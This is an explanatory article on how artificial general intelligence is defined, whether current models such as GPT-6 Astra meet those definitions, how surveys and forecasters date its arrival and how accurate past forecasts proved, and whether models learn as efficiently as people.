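# Is general AI that learns any discipline like a human still far off? The evidence, and what it means for workplace AI rules

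## What would count as AI that can learn any discipline as a human can?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, means artificial intelligence that matches humans across the whole range of intellectual work, unlike single-purpose software such as a chess program. Some researchers and company leaders expect it within a few years, and others think it is decades away. They disagree partly because they often define the term differently. An employer or legislator planning around a forecast needs to know which definition the forecaster used.

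*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud. He used it in 1997 for systems that would rival the human brain and could take over almost any task that had required human intelligence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book put more weight on learning, and required a general AI to be able to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. Later definitions divide along roughly the same line, with some based on what a system can do and others on how readily it learns to do it.

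### How a present-day model learns

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the network over enormous amounts of text. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program slightly adjusts the weights to make the word that actually followed more probable. Developers don't program in grammar or history, but predicting the next word well often depends on both, so the network has to acquire a good deal of knowledge about the world, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

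In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, often ones whose answers a program can check (a calculation, or code that must pass tests), and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, lists both stages, along with alignment training, which teaches a model to stay within what its users intend.

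After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describe current models as "frozen". A user can still teach such a model an unfamiliar board game by pasting the rules into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. But this doesn't change the weights, so a new session without the rules starts from the same place as before. Khoja and Hiscott call this a kind of "amnesia". They argue that human-like continual learning, the ability to keep and build on what one learns on the job, needs a dedicated form of long-term memory, perhaps with lasting changes to the weights.

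Software can cover part of the gap. An agent is a model that uses tools to act in many steps, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. The software around the model, called a harness, feeds it observations, carries out its actions and stores its notes. When a long job filled the context window, earlier harnesses had the model summarize the work so far, which lost details. OpenAI reports that in Codex, its coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier ones. The job adds to these notes but doesn't change the model's weights. People who define general AI disagree about whether that counts as learning.

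### Definitions that measure performance

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly used two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that the median dates for the two were 69 years apart in the same survey, even though the definitions sound almost equivalent because an occupation is made up of tasks. They interpret FAOL as requiring deployment as well as capability, and some respondents may have done the same, although the definition covers only what machines could do. They add that even when the definition stays the same, changing how the question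 is framed can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, gives a more exact test. The panel surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in geopolitical tournaments). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must do this in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

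The word "every" makes this definition hard to satisfy. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fail if it were only a mediocre head teacher. The panel is more lenient than HLMI on price, since HLMI requires the machine to be cheaper. A footnote in the same publication defines the threshold differently, as AI that surpasses top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That wording is stricter about skill but doesn't mention individual occupations, so the panel's definition remains somewhat imprecise despite the care taken over it.

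Company definitions of general AI leave much open. OpenAI's charter describes autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Google DeepMind describes AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) objects that such wording doesn't specify whether the comparison is with the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random. DeepMind researchers had offered one answer in 2023 with a scale of levels. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, a system is "competent" AGI on this scale if it beats the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert" AGI if it beats the 90th percentile.

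Other definitions are economic. Fletcher and Khan write that leaked documents showed Microsoft and OpenAI had tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. They also describe a hiring test favoured by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes the test for a given job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI, and it counts as AGI once it passes for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

### Definitions that measure learning

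François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, argued in 2019 that all such measures of skill can mislead. With enough data and enough tuning on known tasks, developers can get a high score that reveals little about how the system would cope with a task nobody had prepared it for. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, bases its definition of AGI on this idea. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

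This definition comes closest to the ordinary idea of learning any discipline as a person does. It combines breadth with sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs. A system that reads X-rays superbly after training on millions of them would fail the definition, because a medical trainee needs a small fraction of that number. A system can also meet this definition but not a performance-based one, or the reverse. A model given extensive training for each desk job might eventually pass the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's test without being an efficient learner, while an efficient learner that had not yet studied any profession would fail it.

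In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues instead start from the tests psychologists give people. They define AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities ("versatility") and its skill at each ("proficiency"). To measure this, they adapt the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which is based on a century of statistical analysis of how people score on different mental tests. Their ten domains are vision, hearing, speed, mathematics, reading and writing, general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval.

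Each domain carries 10 points out of 100, split among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone. Assessors check the abilities by hand, using the best evaluations available at the time rather than a fixed set of questions, and add up the points. A score of 100 counts as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 in on-the-spot reasoning, and 0 in long-term memory storage, which includes remembering the plot of a film it was shown last weekend.

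Although the framework tests mental abilities rather than job performance, only 11 of its 100 points measure learning directly: 10 for memory storage and 1 for adaptation. A system could score close to 90 and still learn nothing that lasts. Reynolds (2025) criticizes the equal weights for this reason in *From Checklists to Clusters*, and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. The framework's threshold of 100 answers this objection, because a system with no memory can never reach it. The objection is stronger when the score is used to judge how far off general AI is. A score of 57 suggests that a little over half the work is done, but the remaining points may be harder to gain. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to plain averaging. The choice of method can greatly change the result. Under a geometric mean, which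 multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's single zero would bring its total to zero.

Nobody appears to have published scores for newer models. In August 2026 the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the 2025 figures. The much-quoted 57% is therefore the score of a model that is now several generations old.

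Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a broad sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then report the system's percentile in each of ten faculties, including learning, without combining them into a total score. So far they have drawn such profiles only for hypothetical systems. Good tests are scarce for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). These are the faculties where a profile would add most to what people already know.

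### Why "narrow or general" fits badly

The old contrast between a chess program and a person mixes two properties, the breadth of a system's abilities and their level. Musser notes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and that the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

In people the two properties tend to go together. Those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, so an employer who meets a brilliant mathematician can reasonably assume that they can also follow a page of office instructions. The same assumption is unreliable for AI models, whose abilities researchers describe as "jagged". By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6 Astra solves 98% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, which the company lists under professional work. Todd judged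 the models of early 2026 to be superhuman at reading and recall but worse than almost anyone at managing a job of more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Some of these gaps have changed since then, and simple computer use has improved. Still, "narrow" is clearly the wrong word for a system with that range, and "general" encourages people to assume that it can do whatever a similarly talented person could.

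### One system, several verdicts

GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted its release with the words "Welcome to the AGI era".

| Definition | Does physical work count? | Does GPT-6 Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Yes | No |
| FAOL | Yes | No |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | No | Very probably not |
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, if economically valuable | Brockman believes so; the evidence is thin |
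| ARC Prize | Yes as worded, though its tests run on a screen | It does very well on the test; ARC Prize does not call it AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | No published score |

Current AI clearly does not meet the definitions of HLMI and FAOL, since "every task" and "every occupation" include physical work such as plastering a ceiling. For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's test, the evidence is indirect. Besides the AutomationBench result, OpenAI reports 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use, 50.0% on its internal design tasks and 40.9% on its internal data science tasks. These are not the panel's tasks, and without human scores for comparison, they cannot show whether the test has been met. Still, a system that outperformed nine in ten professionals at nearly everything they do, in every desk occupation, would probably score higher.

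The charter's standard of "most economically valuable work" is easier to meet, but the same figures are evidence against AI having met it. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman expressed a personal belief that OpenAI has reached AGI, without arguing from the charter's standard, and left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", no longer tied to any contract, and concludes that it has become a marketing term.

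For learning, the answer depends on the harness, the software that runs the model. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to discount the higher score. ARC Prize publishes both scores and regards the result as a milestone, but it declines to call Astra AGI because the benchmark's games are small, closed worlds with fixed rules, while the definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire.

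Astra's score across the ten domains would probably depend heavily on memory. In Codex, it can search its records to answer a question about a requirement from an earlier stretch of work, which should earn points on some of the memory tasks as worded. Khoja and Hiscott would dispute at least some of that credit, because they call the use of a long context to imitate lasting memory a "capability contortion" that does not hold up over weeks or months. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the inner workings and people do not use the bare model. They concede that, under this approach, a model counts as more intelligent when someone writes better software around it, even if the model itself has not changed. An employer can accept that, but someone who wants to know whether AI learns a trade also needs to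 know whether the stored notes help it handle the hundredth case better than the first.

Excluding physical work also changes what a forecast covers. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors", and DeepMind's 2023 levels also cover only non-physical tasks. Burnell and colleagues' cognitive framework is an exception, since it counts motor movements among the outputs a system may produce. A date for AGI as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel defines it applies to office work and gives no direct information about when a machine could do the work of a plumber or the hands-on half of a nurse's job.

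### Those who say it is here, and those who would drop the term

Before Brockman, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced in a 2023 essay that general AI had arrived. They argued that language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains an open-ended range of other abilities. In humans, language is a separate faculty, and people who lose it to brain damage may still do mathematics or compose music, but Agüera y Arcas sees no such clean separation in the models. His position is consistent so long as "general" refers only to breadth, but it then implies very little about whether a model can do anyone's job.

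Two pioneers of the field doubt that current AI meets this standard. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet, and would learn better than people do from far less reading. This is the sample-efficiency objection again, applied here to pretraining. Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Others hold that the raw intelligence already exists and lacks only the right software around it. Todd answers that some of the gaps look like gaps in skill, and that if building the right software is the hard part and nobody has yet built it, then AGI does not yet exist.

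Others would rather drop the word. Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said he dislikes it. Todd recommends naming specific thresholds instead, such as AI that can automate AI research, or AI that can do most remote work at the cost of a skilled person or less. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* and call the concept flawed even in its most coherent form. They doubt that humans are truly general, and think AI should specialise. Yet the target they propose still requires the ability to learn, and to a higher standard than the human one. It is AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill in where people lack the skill altogether.

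## When do forecasters expect general AI, and how accurate have they been?

Surveys of AI researchers and panels of forecasters mostly give general AI a 50% chance of arriving by around the middle of this century or later. A smaller number of people who follow AI progress full time think it could well arrive before 2030, and a few of them give it roughly even odds of arriving by the end of 2027. These groups are often forecasting different things, and their dates also depend on how the question is worded and how much weight they give to the last few months.

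### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known series of surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues gave estimates. Their combined answers implied a 10% chance of HLMI, the milestone based on tasks, by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For FAOL, the milestone based on whole occupations, they implied a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

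The 2022 forecasts were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL, so in about a year the HLMI date moved 13 years closer and the FAOL date 48 years closer. ChatGPT's release between the two rounds probably explains much of the change. AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six, so the two rounds surveyed somewhat different populations.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the wording of the question alone moved the median forecast for HLMI by two decades. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents to name the year by which an event will have a given probability. It gives the other half a year and asks for the probability. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Respondents asked how long it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely gave a median of 20 years, or 2043. Among those given fixed years, the median probability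 was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years, or 2063. AI Impacts assigns the wording at random, so the two groups should have known equally much about AI. Perhaps someone who has to name a year for a 90% chance of an event has already partly accepted that it will happen, while someone given a fixed year can answer zero.

The gap between forecasts for HLMI and FAOL is even larger, and harder to justify because the two milestones sound nearly equivalent. Even when the wording was otherwise the same, the median respondent expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years and of FAOL in 70. Some respondents may have confused what machines could do with what employers would adopt. Possibly, too, "every task" in the HLMI question makes people think of typical tasks, while "every occupation" in the FAOL question makes them look for the one job that a machine could never do.

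The method of combining the answers widens the gap further. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers, then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. This works tolerably well for HLMI. For FAOL, Adamczewski found that estimates for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so an average of 50% describes almost nobody's view. The confident researchers roughly balance the doubtful ones in 2116, but under the original method the doubters keep the average below 80% until 2843.

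Adamczewski's own analysis combines the answers on tasks and occupations and uses medians instead of averages. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. These figures also depend on choices of method, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is the better way to combine answers. The more useful finding may be how little the researchers agreed. For 2048, the middle half of their answers in effect ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. Quoting 2047 as what AI researchers expect leaves out that spread and the much later answers about occupations, which Adamczewski found writers report far less often.

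Critics often suspect that such surveys attract people with strong views. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, describes how her team tried to prevent this. They invited about 20,000 researchers, every author they could contact from six venues, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and paid people to take part. About 15% responded. The team found some differences between respondents and non-respondents. For example, researchers who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did expected HLMI earlier than other respondents, so a sample that was more representative in this respect would have given slightly earlier dates.

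Selection bias is therefore a modest problem. A bigger problem is that publishing machine learning papers does not train anyone to predict the field's course over thirty years. Grace does not claim that it does, and recommends treating the results as rough estimates.

In a survey published in 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked researchers how likely it was that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely. This figure concerns the method, not the date, although people often cite it as evidence that general AI is far off. A respondent could think that current approaches lack one essential idea and still expect somebody to find it within two years. Developers have also changed their approaches since the survey, so "current approaches" now covers a good deal that respondents could not consider.

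### The expert panel and its arithmetic

In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked experts and superforecasters when they expected AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

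It would be easy to read this as "experts think AGI is more likely than not by 2050", but the 2050 date leaves out the one-in-five chance of no AGI this century. To get the overall probability, one has to multiply:

- By 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, or about 20%.
- By 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40, or about 40%.
- By 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, or about 60%.

The overall chance passes 50% between 2050 and 2065, in about 2057 if it rises evenly between those years. These dates are approximate because they come from multiplying the panel's published median answers to two questions. Multiplying each expert's own answers first and then taking the median could give a different result.

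About 20% by 2039 is still a substantial probability for a standard that a single lagging desk occupation could delay.

An earlier question to the same panel led to a dispute about what the answers meant. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, had asked members to predict how the panel would later describe the pace of AI progress. Its first write-up treated the answers as the chances of each pace occurring. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would enter 25% for rapid progress. Readers would then wrongly conclude that the expert saw a 25% chance of it. The blogger titotal published an explanation of the error. The institute revised both its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*, according to a comment under the post.

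The 2026 AGI question also relies on the panel's later opinion, but forecasters estimate the probability that a majority will agree, which is an ordinary probability. Their answers are still forecasts about experts as well as machines. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, but thinks experts will keep arguing about what the term means for twenty years, should give a late date.

The panel has raised its forecast of how important AI will be by 2040. The institute asked members twice, nine months apart, to place AI on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological importance, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The most common answer among superforecasters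 rose from level 7 to level 8. Both surveys came before the summer and autumn of 2026, when several forecasters revised their dates more sharply.

### Company heads and independent forecasters

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about spring 2030. OpenAI's Greg Brockman now believes AGI is already here. Company leaders need investors, and an early date makes their companies look more valuable. They also see unreleased models months before anyone else. Their incentives are a good reason to check their forecasts against events, but don't show that the forecasts are wrong.

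*AI 2027* came from the AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The title misled many readers. 2027 was the year the group considered most likely for AGI, but its members' median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ widely when a forecast has a long tail, because a forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still put most of the probability on later years.

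The milestones the group forecasts include an "automated coder", which exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so good that a company would rather have it work alone than use a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The milestone closest to general AI is "top-expert-dominating AI", which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

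Members of the AI Futures Project first moved their forecasts later, then earlier. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland reports that his median for AGI moved from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 that November, and remained there in January 2026. By April, coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

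In August the same three people published ranges as well as medians for the automated coder, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 90% chance by October 2070. They share a model and most of their evidence, so the forty-year difference between their 90% dates reflects different judgements.

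Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) last updated their forecasts on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. They changed their forecasts mainly because METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for most of the acceleration.

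Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model. Forecasters should update after seeing something so unlikely, but the surprise also counts against the model, and the group says it does not yet know where the model went wrong. It published the update quickly because of the subject's urgency, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. The group also wants companies to pause or slow down frontier AI development, so it too has a cause that forecasting an early date helps.

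Others who read the same METR report came to less dramatic conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting, partly because they didn't react earlier, when the companies themselves described their pace. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had expected a longer wait, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but objects that they concern only the automation of AI research. They don't show whether an automated researcher could quickly become an expert in everything else.

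Informed forecasters who expect general AI later have changed their estimates less. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil and the AI Futures Project both expect full automation well within the careers of people now starting work, though their forecasts are far apart.

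| Forecaster | Asked or published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | FAOL | 50% by 2116 |
| Adamczewski, from the same answers | 2023 | HLMI and FAOL combined | 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
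| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

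The rows forecast different things. HLMI and FAOL include physical work, but the panel's AGI does not. A superhuman AI researcher need not be able to run a payroll department. Lifland and colleagues also assume that AI development proceeds at nearly full speed, whereas the panel's experts had to allow for wars, regulation and anything else that might delay it.

### Predictions that came too early

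Optimists have been badly wrong about AI before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years. Both deadlines had passed by 1985, when computers still could not reliably recognise a cat in a photograph.

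Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone at the time and still made this mistake, so company leaders and the AI Futures Project could make it too. But Simon and Minsky had a few programs that solved small, well-defined problems, and had to guess whether the methods would extend to everything else. Today's forecasters have years of measurements on systems that already do a wide range of paid work, and can check their short-term predictions every few months.

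### Predictions that came too late

Recent checks have mostly found that forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

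Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025 and made formal predictions there. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was faster progress than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the average forecast, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

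The panel's experts made a similar mistake about time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In spring 2026 the experts expected the longest horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

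Revenue is harder to dismiss than test scores because customers have to pay. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, which many readers thought extreme, underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

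Todd gives two reasons for his errors, which probably apply to other forecasters too. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often made forecasts between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb suddenly without any change in the underlying pace.

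Forecasters' largest error was in mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium problem the previous month and had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Millennium solution holds up, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd had also thought such a solution unlikely, giving it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

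Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI progress too. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents expected the best model to score 88% by the end of that year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but it scored 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concludes that forecasters as a whole should not revise their views much because of such overestimates. Whether forecasters look too cautious or too bold depends on the measure and the year, and bold forecasts did unusually well in 2026. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

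### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027* gave numbers and dates for its predictions, so they can be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast reality had moved on each measure compared with the scenario. Overall, they estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, changes that take twelve months in the scenario would take about eighteen and a half.

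The result depends somewhat on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped the predictions into categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, but they trust that figure less. The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI was also speeding up software research less than Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected, mainly because they had overestimated the speed-up at the start.

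A forecast's grade can depend on which version of the forecast is used. METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, because that curve contained an error. A grader's sympathies could therefore decide whether the prediction is called accurate or a clear miss.

The scores have since risen. A preliminary check in July 2026 gave 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They were grading their own work and may have been generous, but they list their failures in detail, and others can easily check some of the figures, such as revenue. Falling a few months behind each year is a respectable result for a scenario that many people took for science fiction. But the grading so far covers only the early part of the scenario, in which AI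 companies do roughly what they were already doing, but faster. The boldest claims are about 2027, when the scenario predicts that AI will take over AI research, and the 2025 figures can't confirm them.

### From missed test scores to a date for general AI

A forecaster who underestimated progress on FrontierMath has not necessarily underestimated progress toward general AI. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on tests than people who expected it later. Anyone who gave a later date because they expected test scores to rise slowly now has a weaker case and should bring that date forward. But some people expect scores to rise quickly and still give a late date, because they think the tests leave out much of what jobs require. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company that Erdil co-founded.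 Rapid progress on long, ill-defined work would refute Erdil's view, but rapid progress on tests does not.

It is also unclear how large a correction to make. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was more than three years too late. If the panel's experts are too late by the same number of years, their 2050 forecast becomes roughly 2046. But Todd also expected progress to take four or five years, and it took thirteen months. If the panel's remaining 24 years are too long by a similar factor, of four or five, the forecast becomes about 2031. Neither calculation is sound unless general AI depends on the same kind of progress as solving mathematics problems.

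In mathematics, forecasters seem to have misjudged the order of AI's progress as well as its speed. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected HLMI in 2047, and those surveyed in 2024 expected AI to solve a famous mathematics problem in about 2054. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, but researchers seem to have thought the hardest mathematics would be one of the last things machines mastered, at about the time they could do everything else. But AI was solving important open problems by the hundred while it still failed at much ordinary office work. How hard people find a task is a poor guide to when AI will manage it, so AI may suddenly gain some abilities that now look decades off and take years to gain others that look trivial.

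Older forecasts deserve less weight. The survey behind 2047 and 2116 is three years old, and the panel answered before most of the events that led forecasters to revise their dates in the autumn of 2026. The same experts would probably give earlier dates today. Still, Lifland's median for AGI was 2035 as recently as January 2026, and by November he and his colleagues saw at least a one-in-three chance of AGI before 2028. Forecasts that change this much in ten months could move later again, as the group's did in 2025.

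## Can today's AI learn something new as efficiently as a person?

The best AI models now learn unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical person, although in March 2026 they could barely play the same games. These games are a narrow test, and there is much less evidence on how efficiently models can learn a profession over months or years. Learning speed matters to the debate because many people who think general AI is far off accept that models have impressive skills but object that they learn too slowly, so rising test scores do little to change their minds.

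### The argument from slow learning

The argument has four steps:

1. General intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills quickly, from little experience. A large stock of skills is not the same thing.
2. AI models acquire their skills slowly, from far more data than any person ever sees.
3. More data and computing power give models more skills, but don't make them much faster learners.
4. General AI therefore depends on a discovery that nobody has made yet, and is probably a long way off.

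The first step is Chollet's definition of intelligence.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, illustrates the second. It began by imitating a large collection of human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice. Professionals reach the top with far less, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much experience as they do.

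Sceptics doubt that more data can close such a gap, because for many skills the data doesn't exist. Therapists rarely record their sessions, and companies don't publish transcripts of their negotiations. The world also keeps changing after a system is trained. AlphaStar stopped learning when its training ended, so an opponent who played it often enough could study its weaknesses, but AlphaStar would learn nothing about the opponent.

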